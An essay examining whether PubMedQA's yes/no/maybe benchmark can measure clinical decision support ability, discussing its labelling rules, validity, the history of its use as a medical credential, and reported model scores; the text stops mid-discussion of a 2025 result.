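# PubMedQA as a proxy for clinical decision support: what its yes/no/maybe format can and cannot measure

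## What PubMedQA is and why it came to stand for clinical ability

PubMedQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, that tests how well a computer program can read medical research. Its questions come from the titles of articles in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's search engine for biomedical literature. For each question, the program reads the article's abstract without its conclusion, then answers yes, no or maybe. When Jin, Dhingra and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *PubMedQA* (2019), the leading programs were text classifiers, each trained for one task. Most programs tested on it now are large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers often report a model's PubMedQA score next to its results on medical licensing questions, as a sign of medical ability.

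A PubMedQA item does not present an individual patient, so a score alone cannot support a claim about clinical reasoning, drug safety or usefulness on a ward. Such a claim needs a further argument, which depends a good deal on what the items are like.

### An example item

Jin and colleagues illustrate the format with a 2011 article titled "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" Statins are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often follows heart surgery, and bypass grafting is an operation that routes blood around narrowed heart arteries.

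The model receives the question and its context, which is the abstract minus its conclusion. According to the context here, statins have anti-inflammatory effects and may protect against atrial fibrillation, and 221 patients had the operation at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. After surgery, 26% of patients developed the irregular rhythm, with rates of 16% in the statin group and 33% in the non-statin group. The p-value was 0.005, so a gap that wide would be rare if the groups did not really differ.

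The model is not given the article's conclusion, which PubMedQA calls the long answer. In this case, the conclusion is that statin therapy before surgery "seems to reduce AF development after CABG" (AF is atrial fibrillation, and CABG is coronary artery bypass grafting). The label, the answer counted as correct, is "yes".

To get this item right, a model has to find the sentence that compares the two groups and see that it favours statins. This is fairly easy because the sentence describes the rate in the statin group as "significantly lower". The label doesn't reflect the word "seems" or the fact that the evidence came from one hospital (a larger randomised trial has since tested the same question). The annotators deliberately recorded what the paper's results indicate, because under a stricter rule almost every item would be a "maybe".

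### The three subsets and the standard test

When Jin and colleagues collected their data, about 760,000 PubMed articles had a question as their title, and about 120,000 of those had a structured abstract, with headings such as Methods and Results. The team checked 2,173 of the titles by hand and found 1,091 that could not be answered with yes, no or maybe, such as "Otolaryngology externships and the match: Productive or futile?" They made three subsets from the remaining question-titled articles and a separate pool of articles whose titles were statements.

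| Subset | Items | Where the question comes from | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1,000 | Original question titles | By hand: 55.2% yes, 33.8% no, 11.0% maybe |
| Unlabelled | 61,200 | Original question titles | None |
| Generated | 211,300 | Statement titles that a program turned into questions | By rule: 92.8% yes, 7.2% no |

Two medical degree candidates labelled the 1,000 items, and only one of them read the conclusion. They discussed any item they disagreed on and dropped it if they could not settle on an answer.

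The generated subset is much cruder. A program took a title such as "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome", put "Do" in front of it and labelled it "yes". It labelled titles with a negated verb "no" and never used "maybe". Jin and colleagues meant these items for training, and they contain about thirteen "yes" answers for every "no".

The standard test uses 500 of the 1,000 labelled items; the other 500 are for development. Jin and colleagues define two settings. In the reasoning-required setting, the model receives only the question and the context. In the easier, reasoning-free setting, it receives the conclusion and only has to convert it to "yes", "no" or "maybe". A PubMedQA score normally means accuracy in the reasoning-required setting. In 2019 the best program reached 68.1%, compared with 78.0% for a single annotator and 55.2%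 for a program that always answered "yes".

The team read 200 of the labelled items to see what answering them involves. In 36.5%, the question was whether some factor influences an outcome. In another 26.0%, it was whether a therapy is good or necessary, the type closest to a treatment decision. Most of the rest were about whether two things are related or whether a statement is true. Nearly all the items (96.5%) required some reasoning about numbers, usually a comparison between groups of patients. In 75.5% of the items, the abstract also explained in words what the numbers meant, as the statin abstract does, while in 21.0% it gave only the numbers.

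### What its makers claimed for it

The claims in the 2019 paper are mostly about reading. Jin and colleagues call PubMedQA "an ideal benchmark for testing scientific reasoning abilities" because the same people wrote both the question and the text that answers it, so the text is always relevant. In other reading tests of the period, paid workers wrote questions about other people's passages.

Near its end, the PubMedQA paper reports that the dataset's articles contain a higher share of topics from clinical studies, such as pregnancy outcomes, risk assessment and survival analysis, than 200,000 recent PubMed articles. The team writes that the dataset therefore "has the potential to assist evidence-based medicine", the practice of basing clinical decisions on good clinical studies. This is a hope about later use, based on the articles' subject matter. The paper's experiments compare how well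 programs and an annotator match the answer key, and none involves a treatment decision.

### How it became a medical credential

The larger claim dates from MultiMedQA, a collection of seven question sets that Google researchers released as a preprint in late 2022 and in *Nature* the following July. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) combined PubMedQA with questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA), questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), the clinical parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU) and three sets of health questions from the public. They presented the collection as a benchmark "to assess the clinical knowledge and question-answering capabilities" of language models. Their model Flan-PaLM scored 79.0% on PubMedQA, the best result at the time.

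PubMedQA is a slightly odd fit for the collection. Singhal and colleagues describe it as calling for "medical research comprehension skills" and class it as closed domain, which means that the model must infer the answer from a text it receives. The exam questions are open domain, so the model has to supply the medical knowledge. The paper's title is about knowledge that a model encodes, but PubMedQA requires less of that knowledge than any other multiple-choice set in the collection.

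Flan-PaLM's developers write that multiple-choice tasks are "inherently easier" than clinical work, where someone has to draw information out of a patient and form it into an assessment and a plan. They had clinicians read the model's free-text answers to 140 questions from the public, one clinician per answer. The clinicians judged that 29.7% of the answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.7% of answers that other clinicians had written. Although Flan-PaLM led the field on PubMedQA, its developers considered its advice unfit for medical use. After further tuning on examples that clinicians had chosen, the share of potentially harmful answers fell to 5.9%.

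Later users adopted the grouping more readily than the caution. Hugging Face's *The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard* (2024) announced a public ranking of models by accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and six parts of MMLU. It fairly describes PubMedQA as a test of whether a model can "comprehend and reason over scientific biomedical literature", but calls the whole ranking a "robust assessment" of medical knowledge and reasoning that should help bring about "better patient care and outcomes". To illustrate the stakes, it cites a case in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, recommended the antibiotic tetracycline for a pregnant patient after correctly explaining why pregnant patients should not take it. A PubMedQA item could not expose that error because it doesn't ask for a recommendation or describe an individual patient. In the press, heise online's *LLMs as physician assistants* described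 the ranking even more broadly, as a benchmark "to assess the use of LLMs in the healthcare sector".

PubMedQA is also part of MedHELM, Stanford University's suite of medical tests for AI models. CRFM's *MedHELM* documentation lists its intended users as data scientists at health systems who are comparing models for medical use. These users have purchasing decisions to make, and PubMedQA scores are among the results they see.

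Model developers still report the score. Three releases from 2025 and 2026 show the range of what they infer from it.

MedGemma is Google's family of open models for medical text and images. Google offers them in its *MedGemma 1 model card* to developers who want to build "healthcare-based AI applications". Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *MedGemma Technical Report*, call them "highly competitive on challenging text-only medical benchmark tasks" and include PubMedQA among those tasks. This is a reasonable claim about benchmark performance.

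In the January 2026 model card for the next version, MedGemma 1.5, on Hugging Face's *medgemma-1.5-4b-it* page, Google lists PubMedQA among tests of "medical knowledge and reasoning" and says the new model delivers "improved accuracy on medical text reasoning". Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.1% on MedQA and from 67.6% to 89.6% on questions about synthetic patient records. On PubMedQA it fell from 73.4% to 68.2%, slightly below the 68.4% of the general-purpose model from which Google built the MedGemma line. One pair of models is limited evidence, but it is strange for the scores to move so far in different directions if all three tests measure medical reasoning.

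Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, draw the boldest inference, that "medical competence does not degrade uniformly under compression but splits by task type". In *MedLLM*, they trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), about a seventieth of the size of the usual small medical models. They fine-tuned it on 211,269 PubMedQA items, the size of the generated subset. The model came within 2.9 percentage points of a 7-billion-parameter medical model on PubMedQA, whose questions they call context-grounded, but stayed close to the lowest score the task allows on MedQA's patient vignettes.

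Rahman and colleagues themselves explain the PubMedQA result by noting that the answer is "recoverable from the provided passage". A model can therefore do respectably on PubMedQA while knowing very little medicine, and it is not obvious why finding an answer in a passage should count as half of medical competence.

### What a drug decision involves

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information or recommendations for a decision about a particular patient's care. The term covers a lot, from pop-up allergy warnings to programs that propose a diagnosis. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which of these products it will regulate as medical devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, sets out the current line. Software falls outside device regulation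 if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

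Software that advises patients directly remains a device.

That list includes peer-reviewed studies as a legitimate input, so PubMedQA is relevant to clinical decision support. In one of the FDA's examples, software matches a patient's details to published research. In another, software ranks cancer drugs for a patient from a database of clinical studies, and the agency expects it to show the doctor the warnings on the drug's label and how strong each study is (the number of patients, whether there was randomisation, what the comparison group received). Besides reading a study, the software must judge how far to trust it and whether it applies to the patient.

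A single decision about a drug has at least seven parts. The guidance illustrates each one with examples, though it does not set them out as a checklist.

- **Patient.** Age, diagnoses, allergies, test results and current medicines. One example is software that lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs from a patient's cholesterol levels and demographic details.
- **Indication.** Whether this drug is a treatment for this condition, for instance according to its approved labelling.
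- **Dose.** Software for people with diabetes may calculate an insulin dose from the carbohydrates in a meal, the blood sugar beforehand and the exercise planned for afterwards.
- **Interactions.** What happens when the drug meets the others that the patient takes.
- **Contraindications.** Reasons not to give it at all: a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker.
- **Monitoring.** What to check during treatment. When a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, software may flag low potassium or magnesium.
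- **Alternatives.** Other drugs for the same condition, or another drug on the hospital's approved list.

The "yes" in the statin item bears on only one part of this list, the indication, and only for the average patient in one study. It doesn't specify a statin or a dose. A doctor about to prescribe a statin would still have to work through the other six parts.

### Three ways a test can be valid

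Psychologists have terms for the gap between a test and what it is supposed to measure. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to medical AI in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, using the Beck Depression Inventory, a depression questionnaire, as their running example.

*Criterion validity* is the degree to which scores agree with, or predict, an outside outcome that matters. A depression questionnaire has it if the people who score high are the ones psychiatrists diagnose with depression after examining them separately. A medical benchmark would have it if models with higher scores did better on real patients' cases.

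*Content validity* is the degree to which a test's items represent the whole range of what the test is said to cover. A 1982 evaluation compared the depression questionnaire with the nine official criteria for depression at the time. The questionnaire covered six of them well and two in part, and it had no question about agitation. Alaa and colleagues suggest checking PubMedQA in the same way, by comparing the medical concepts in its items with those in the health records of the patients a model would serve.

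*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is meant to measure. If some people score high on a questionnaire because they misread the questions, the scores partly reflect reading ability. Many psychologists now treat construct validity as the overarching concept and the other two types of validity as kinds of evidence for it.

A person who can interpret the results section of a surgical study has usually been through medical training and gained other abilities from it, so examiners can assume a good deal about human candidates. Alaa and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to assume that exams made for people serve the same purpose for models. They are writing about licensing exams, but the point applies at least as strongly to a reading test. The tiny model of Rahman and colleagues, for example, reads abstracts almost as well as a model seventy times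 its size but can do very little with a patient vignette.

### The case for the proxy

PubMedQA scores serve as a proxy for a model's performance in real care, which is harder to measure and has rarely been studied. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026 and found that 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Only 84 were randomised trials. Among the trials that named a model, the median trial tested one released 21 months before the trial's publication, and 62% tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. A hospital considering a model released this month will therefore find no trial of it, but can get a PubMedQA score in an afternoon.

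Nobody seems to have written out the argument for relying on that score in full, but its users appear to assume four things.

1. *Reading evidence is part of good care.* Evidence-based medicine asks clinicians to act on the findings of clinical studies, and the FDA accepts such studies as a basis for software recommendations. A model that misreads a comparison between two groups of patients will pass the mistake on to whoever consults it. This makes reading skill necessary for some kinds of decision support. The proxy needs more than that: differences in reading skill have to track differences in the quality of the advice.

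2. *The items are real research questions.* Researchers asked them because they wanted to know the answer, and they collected data from patients to find out. An exam question, by contrast, comes from an examiner who already knows the answer and who has tidied the case to fit. How much this realism is worth depends on whether the label preserves what the researchers found, and on whether what they found was true.

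3. *Grading is exact and cheap.* There are three permitted answers and one of them is correct. A computer can mark 500 items at once, with no clinician present and no dispute about partial credit; Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM PubMedQA* page records each answer simply as 1 or 0. Clinicians' ratings of free text are slow and expensive, and two clinicians may differ. The price of exactness is that everything a model might add to its answer, such as a warning or a reason for doubt, goes unmarked.

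4. *Results are comparable across models and years.* The questions have stayed the same since 2019, so a developer can place a new model on the same scale as an old one. *From Small to Large* (2026) does this when it sets the best score among its 2026 models, 81.6%, beside the 81.2% that OpenAI's GPT-4 reached in 2023. The comparison holds only if the testers used the same items in the same way and if neither model had met them in training. The items at least are not always the same: the standard test has 500 questions, while the Stanford AIMS Lab describes its version as having 1,000.

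## The labelling rules: what "yes", "no" and "maybe" record

Anyone who uses PubMedQA as a proxy for clinical decision support assumes that its labels preserve what the researchers found. The labelling rules that Jin and colleagues describe work well enough for a reading test. The labels are much weaker as summaries of medical evidence, because "no" covers both treatments that don't work and studies too small to show whether a treatment works, and "maybe" has little to do with doubt.

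### From 2,173 titles to 1,000 items

Jin and colleagues picked articles at random from those with a question as their title and a conclusion in their abstract. The two annotators then took each article through the same steps:

1. If yes, no or maybe could not answer the title, they discarded the article.
2. The first annotator read the question, the context and the conclusion, and chose a label.
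3. The second annotator read only the question and the context, and chose a label.
4. If the two choices matched, that label became final.
5. If the choices differed, the annotators discussed the item. They either agreed on a label or discarded the item.

The first annotator mostly had to reduce the abstract's conclusion to "yes", "no" or "maybe". The second had to work out the answer from the results, as a model must in the standard test.

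The two annotators often disagreed. The first annotator's choices matched the final label on 90.4% of the test items and the second's on 78.0%. Since a label became final without discussion when the annotators agreed, they must have initially disagreed on between 22% and 32% of the test set, and the first annotator's choice must have prevailed more often. The labels therefore lean towards the papers' own conclusions and can reflect an author's optimism about the results.

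TensorFlow's *pubmed qa* page lists both annotators' choices as separate fields next to the final label. A tester could use them to check whether a model fails mainly on the items that divided the annotators. The usual accuracy figure uses only the final label, so an item the annotators initially disagreed on counts the same as one they agreed on from the start.

Discarding articles affects content validity, and the check for answerable titles had the larger effect, removing 1,091 of the 2,173 titles. One removed title, about bladder cancer, ended "What Is Missing for a Better Therapeutic Approach?" For the unlabelled subset, a program made this check by removing titles that began with a question word, such as "what" or "which", and titles that offered a choice between several things. The program agreed with the first annotator more than 93% of the time, so these two forms probably account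 for most of what the annotators discarded.

Many prescribing questions take these forms. "Which drug?", "What dose?" and "How often should we check the potassium?" all begin with a question word, and "Drug A or drug B?" offers a choice. Of the seven parts of a drug decision, dose, monitoring and alternatives are affected most. Such questions can be rephrased ("Is 20 mg better than 10 mg?"), but PubMedQA contains the rephrased version only if a researcher happened to use it as a title. The loss matters much less for a test of reading, because comparing two groups of patients takes about the same skill whatever the grammar of the title.

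The annotators discarded far fewer items over disagreements. Of the 2,173 titles, 1,082 passed the first check, and the labelled subset has 1,000 items. If all 1,000 came from those 1,082, the annotators discarded at most 82 articles at the discussion stage, or fewer than 8%. Two medically trained readers could not agree on the findings of these papers even after discussing them, and a doctor probably needs more help with such papers than with clear ones. Without the disputed papers, a model gets no credit for noticing that a study fails to settle its own question.

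### What each label means

Jin and colleagues list their criteria in an appendix. Almost any treatment helps some patients and not others, so a strict rule would have made "maybe" the answer to too many questions, and they adopted the looser rules below. Their example is the question "Do patients benefit from drug X?"

| Label | When the annotators used it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The treated and untreated groups differ significantly on an outcome | Whether the difference is big enough to matter |
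| No | The groups do not differ significantly | Whether the drug has no effect or the study could not detect one |
| Maybe | The answer is yes under some conditions and no under others, or yes for only some of the treatments or diseases in the question | Which conditions, treatments or diseases |

These rules fit comparisons between groups best, but some items contain no comparison. One title asks whether breastbone fractures in children are rare and often overlooked, and the context describes four children a hospital treated over two years. The annotators had no significant difference to look for, so they had to judge whether the description supported the title.

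**Yes.** By convention, a difference is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This is a test against chance, and a very small benefit can pass it if the study is large. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 234 significant survival results from cancer trials. It set the threshold for a worthwhile benefit at a 20% reduction in the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which patients die or relapse. For 25 of the results (11%), the treatment's benefit was more likely than not to be below that threshold.

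One of their examples is a trial in advanced bowel cancer, in which doctors added the drug cetuximab to standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 19.9 months with cetuximab and 18.6 months without it (p = 0.04). Under PubMedQA's rule, the answer to "Does adding cetuximab improve survival?" would be "yes". Efthimiou and colleagues estimate a 98% probability that cetuximab helps at all, and an 8% probability that it reaches the 20% threshold. The combination also caused more side effects, including diarrhoea, vomiting and a higher risk of infection, so a patient could accept that the answer is "yes" and still sensibly refuse the drug.

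The **"no"** label is more likely to mislead. As Halsey explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025), a high p-value is not evidence that a treatment has no effect, although a low one is evidence against that. Small studies often miss real effects, and larger ones sometimes do. *Replication of null results* gives the standard example of a study with 80% power, which will miss a real effect of the size its designers assumed one time in five.

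The statin item shows how easily this could change a label. Suppose the hospital had operated on a quarter as many patients, and 3 of the 19 on statins and 10 of the 31 not on them had developed the irregular rhythm. The percentages would be almost the same as the real 16% and 33%, and so would the estimated effect of statins, but the p-value would rise from 0.005 to about 0.2 and the label would become "no".

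Efthimiou and colleagues describe a real example, a trial that compared the drug blinatumomab with chemotherapy in children and young adults whose leukaemia had returned. The estimated hazard of relapse or death was 30% lower with the drug, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 53% lower to 3% higher. Since the interval includes no difference, the result is not statistically significant and PubMedQA's rule gives "no". Efthimiou and colleagues calculate a 96% probability that the drug is better than chemotherapy, assuming no earlier knowledge about it.

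In one analysis of 169 non-significant results from leading journals, 26 (15%) had a probability of benefit above 90%. If none of the treatments worked, chance alone would put about 8% of non-significant results above that mark, so perhaps half of the 26 are real effects that the trials narrowly failed to detect. Of the other 143 results, some came from trials large enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit, and others were uninformative.

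Researchers can show that a treatment has no meaningful effect by using an equivalence test, as Halsey recommends. They choose the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the data exclude anything larger. PubMedQA would label a study that passes this test "no", and would give the same label to a study with too few patients. It would presumably also label a study "no" if the drug made patients worse, since those patients did not benefit.

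This is most worrying for questions about harm. Another PubMedQA title is "Does ibuprofen increase perioperative blood loss during hip arthroplasty?" (arthroplasty is joint replacement). If a small study found somewhat more bleeding with ibuprofen but no statistically significant difference, the correct answer under the rule would be "no". A surgeon could easily take that to mean the drug is safe. A model that replied "this study is too small to tell" would give better advice, but a tester would have to mark it wrong or try to fit it into one of the three labels.

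Jin and colleagues write in the main text that they added "maybe" to "cover uncertain instances", but their appendix defines it more narrowly, as a label for mixed findings. If a drug helped patients under 70 and did nothing for older ones, the label would be "maybe" even if both findings were beyond doubt. A doctor could learn from the paper what to do for a patient of 50 and for a patient of 80, but the label would be "maybe" for both. An inconclusive study of a single drug is labelled "no", though in ordinary speech it would be the most natural use of "maybe".

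Answering "maybe" is also different from abstaining, which means declining to answer because the information is insufficient. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), which describes a method for managing uncertainty in medical models, treats yes, no and maybe as three ordinary answers and counts abstentions separately. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports tests of models on medical multiple-choice questions with and without an option to abstain. Three Qwen3 models abstained on 3% to 40% of questions, depending on the model and set-up, and their accuracy fell every time the option was available. PubMedQA has no such option, and "maybe" is the right answer to only 11% of its labelled items, so a model that answers "maybe" whenever it is unsure will usually be marked wrong.

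"Maybe" describes a study's findings, not the model's confidence in its answer. A model can assign a 95% probability to the findings being mixed. It can also answer "yes" when it rates "yes" only slightly more probable than "no", and it will get the same mark as a model that gives "yes" a probability of 100%. To measure calibration, which is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, a tester has to collect the model's confidence in each answer as well as the label.

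The fault here lies in the choice of labels, since other closed formats separate some of these cases. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a benchmark called MedEvidence from 100 systematic reviews, which are studies that gather and weigh the existing research on a question. Its 284 questions ask whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. There are five permitted answers:

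- higher
- lower
- no difference
- uncertain effect, when the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion
- insufficient data, when no study had enough data to analyse

In the MedEvidence benchmark, Polzak and colleagues gave 24 models the underlying studies and graded their answers by exact match. The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They tended to choose a more definite answer that looked plausible. PubMedQA's answer key has no category that would reveal this weakness. MedEvidence solves only part of the problem, because its annotators also recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference".

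### What the statin label leaves out

In *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?*, Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou (2011) looked back at 221 patients their hospital had already treated. They excluded 14 because of earlier atrial fibrillation and 4 because of valve surgery at the same time as the bypass. Of the remaining 203, 77 had been taking statins before the operation and 126 had not.

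The two rates, 16% (12 of 77 patients) and 33% (42 of 126), differ by 17 percentage points, so about 6 patients (1/0.17 = 5.9) would have to take a statin for one of them to avoid atrial fibrillation. Doctors call this the number needed to treat and often find it more useful than a p-value. The estimate here is quite uncertain, because a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 29 points, which gives a number needed to treat of anywhere from 3 or 4 to 16.

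All of this holds only if the statins caused the difference. Nobody assigned these patients to take statins or go without, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect heart rhythm. Sakamoto and colleagues tried to account for this with a multivariate analysis, which estimates the effect of statins while holding other recorded characteristics constant. After this adjustment, the odds of atrial fibrillation were 67% lower with statins, but the confidence interval ran from 89% to 0.2% lower, and the p-value of 0.05 was on the edge of significance.

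| What a prescriber would want to know | What the abstract contains |
|---|---|
| Size of the effect | 16% against 33%, or about 6 patients treated per case avoided |
| Precision | An adjusted estimate anywhere from a very large benefit to almost none |
| Study design | Retrospective, at one hospital, without randomisation |
| Drug and dose | "Statin" only, with no drug name and no dose |
| Harms | Nothing |
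| Type of patient | Bypass patients with no earlier atrial fibrillation and no valve surgery |

The label "yes" records none of this. The model receives the size of the effect, the design and the type of patient in the context, and a good model may well use them, but it gets the same mark if it relies only on the words "significantly lower". A PubMedQA score therefore can't distinguish a model that accounts for the weak design from one that doesn't. Software that recommends drugs from published studies needs to account for weak designs, because the FDA expects it to show doctors how strong each study is.

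The abstract omits the drug, the dose and the harms, so even a perfect reader could not supply them. These details can matter a good deal. *Dose dependent effect of statins on postoperative atrial fibrillation after cardiac surgery* found no association between statin use as a whole and atrial fibrillation among 1,936 patients, but those taking more than 20 mg of simvastatin a day had less of it. Only later trials can settle whether the benefit in the 2011 study was real, but the label would be correct under PubMedQA's rules either way.

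### Which items resemble a bedside question

Jin and colleagues give examples of each question type, and these vary a lot in how close they come to a doctor's daily work.

The questions closest to clinical decisions are about whether a therapy is good or necessary, and they make up 26.0% of the 200 sampled items. A cancer specialist might want to know the answer to "Is external palliative radiotherapy for gallbladder carcinoma effective?" before seeing a patient. "Should circumcision be performed in childhood?" is worded like a request for a recommendation, but it concerns children in general, and the answer depends partly on values that no abstract can settle.

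Questions about whether a factor influences an outcome (36.5%) vary more in their relevance to clinical decisions. The ibuprofen question is in this group and is clearly relevant to prescribing. Another, "Does reducing spasticity translate into functional benefit?", is about whether relieving muscle stiffness helps people do more. The answer is useful background for choosing a treatment, but the question isn't about a particular one.

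The other two main types of question are further from clinical decisions. Questions about whether two things are related (18.0%) include "Can PRISM predict length of PICU stay?", where PRISM is a severity score and a PICU is an intensive care unit for children. The answer might help a hospital plan its beds. Questions about whether a statement is true (18.0%) include one on whether a rare kind of gallbladder inflammation can lead to cancer. A "yes" might change how closely a surgeon follows a patient, but the surgeon would have to decide what change to make.

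By a strict count, about a quarter of the items are treatment questions. Including every question about whether something influences an outcome raises the share to 62.5%. Neither count includes a question about an individual patient, because the titles come from studies of groups.

The answer to "Does drug X help?" may be a well-supported "yes" even when the right answer to "Should this patient, with poor kidney function, take X at this dose?" is "no". A trial can answer the first question for the kind of people who took part in it. To answer the second, a doctor also has to know whether the kidneys clear X from the body, because if they do, a normal dose can build up to a harmful level in this patient. The doctor then has to find out whether the trial included people with kidney disease, whether a lower dose would still work, and what else the patient could take.

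An average result doesn't show whether a particular patient will benefit, even if that patient closely resembles the people in the study. Taken at face value, the statin figures mean that 33 of 100 similar patients would develop atrial fibrillation without statins and 16 would with them. If the drug causes no extra cases, 17 patients benefit, 16 develop atrial fibrillation anyway, and 67 would never have had it. The answer to the research question is "yes", but the statin makes no difference to this outcome for 83 of the 100. Efthimiou and colleagues warn about the same confusion of average and individual benefit in trial reports. A 97% probability that a drug is better than placebo on average does not mean that a given patient has a 97% chance of benefiting.

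### What a closed answer buys

One remedy is to let models answer in their own words, so that they can mention a weak study design or a missing dose. Because clinicians are expensive, developers increasingly use another model to grade these answers, and the choice of grader can affect the scores more than it should.

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested this on HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which a judge model marks each reply against criteria written by medical experts. They had two judges score one model's replies to 500 conversations. The official judge, GPT-4.1, gave an average of 0.247, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.420. The replies were identical, so the difference of 0.173 came entirely from the judges. It was about ten times the variation between repeated runs with the same judge, so a developer could report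 a large improvement by switching judges, without changing the model.

With PubMedQA this cannot happen once the tester has a clear "yes", "no" or "maybe" to compare with the label. This is especially useful for comparing models over several years. Testers still have some discretion over replies that fit none of the three labels. *MedBayes-Lite* describes a rule that converts such replies to the nearest label where possible and leaves the others out of the accuracy figure. Polzak and colleagues count any reply that does not match as wrong. Suppose a model gives usable answers to 450 of 500 questions and gets 360 right. Its accuracy is 80% if the tester leaves out the unusable replies and 72% if they count as errors. Unlike a judge's taste, though, such a rule is easy to publish and copy.

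Exact grading is also possible with questions that include more clinical detail than PubMedQA's. Ren and colleagues chose a multiple-choice format for their benchmark, MR-Bench, because they wanted stable scores, and they built it from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. In one of its two tasks, the model receives a patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and part of the medication list, and must pick the missing drugs from eight options. Many of the wrong options are drugs with known interactions with the correct ones. The model still doesn't have to come up with the candidates itself, as a doctor would, or explain its choice. But the answer depends on the patient, and a computer can mark it as easily as a "yes". Defenders of closed answers are right about grading, but their argument supports a benchmark like MR-Bench at least as well as it supports PubMedQA.

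PubMedQA's format measures only how often a model classifies a study's reported result in the same way as two medically trained readers. This meant comparing groups of patients in 57.5% of the sampled items and, in most of the others, interpreting figures for one group or parts of it. The items that give only numbers, about a fifth of the sample, are probably the best test of this skill. One abstract reports that 12.4% of patients under 70 died within 30 days, compared with 22% of those over 70, and leaves the reader to see that the older patients did worse. A model that does this reliably could help a researcher sort several hundred abstracts, provided that somebody checks how many patients were in the studies marked "no".

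## Scores: what accuracy on 500 questions can show

Accuracy on PubMedQA's standard test is the share of 500 answers that match the labels, so each question is worth 0.2 percentage points. Scores rose quickly until the end of 2022 and have changed little since. Many slightly exceed the 78.0% scored by a single human annotator, but the few models with fuller published results do much worse than the annotator on "maybe". The scores of leading models often differ by only a few questions.

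### From 55% to 82%

The best program that Jin and colleagues tested in 2019 was BioBERT, a text classifier that other researchers had trained on biomedical articles. After further training on only the labelled development items, it scored about 57%, barely more than always answering "yes" would. Its accuracy rose to 68.1% when it was also trained on the generated subset and on unlabelled items that another program had answered.

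In 2022, language models matched the annotator who worked without seeing the conclusion. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on computer code. They showed it five worked examples, had it write 100 step-by-step answers to each question and took the most common final answer. Codex answered 391 of the 500 questions correctly (78.2%), one more than the annotator.

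The benchmark's official leaderboard, on the PubMedQA website, records what followed. These are some of its entries, with the baseline and the second human score added from the 2019 paper:

| Date | Model or reader | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Always "yes" | 55.2% | 0.24 |
| 2019 | BioBERT | 68.1% | 0.53 |
| 2019 | One annotator, without the conclusion | 78.0% | 0.72 |
| 2019 | One annotator, with the conclusion | 90.4% | 0.84 |
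| March 2022 | BioLinkBERT (large) | 72.2% | not given |
| December 2022 | Codex | 78.2% | not given |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 79.0% | not given |
| January 2023 | GPT-3.5 with Z-Code++ | 79.6% | 0.56 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 75.2% | not given |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 81.8% | not given |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 82.0% | not given |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 79.7% | not given |

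The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from April 2024, so 82.0% is its top score but not necessarily the current record.

Codex scored 60.2% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% the following year. Accuracy rose by 26 points on MedQA between the two models, but by less than 4 points on PubMedQA.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent scores on the standard test are in the same range. The best of the 2026 models in *From Small to Large* got 81.6%. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, October 2026) reported 79.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on PubMedQA's training data. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which had no such training and answered without step-by-step reasoning, got 78.4% on the same 500 items. These scores show that a model small enough to run on a laptop can match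 Flan-PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. Li's model and Gemma are both small open models, so their scores do not show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

Two much higher figures are also in circulation, and neither comes from the standard test.

The first is 95.0%, reported in *CURE* (Elshaer and Rashed, 2025). CURE is an ensemble of several models. The main model, Qwen3-30B, first classifies its confidence in answering the question as sufficient or not. If it is not, two other models answer the question, and the main model reconsiders it using their answers. Elshaer and Rashed describe PubMedQA as a yes/no dataset, and their published prompt for this second stage allows only answer A or answer B. They tested 1,000 items but do not name the subset.

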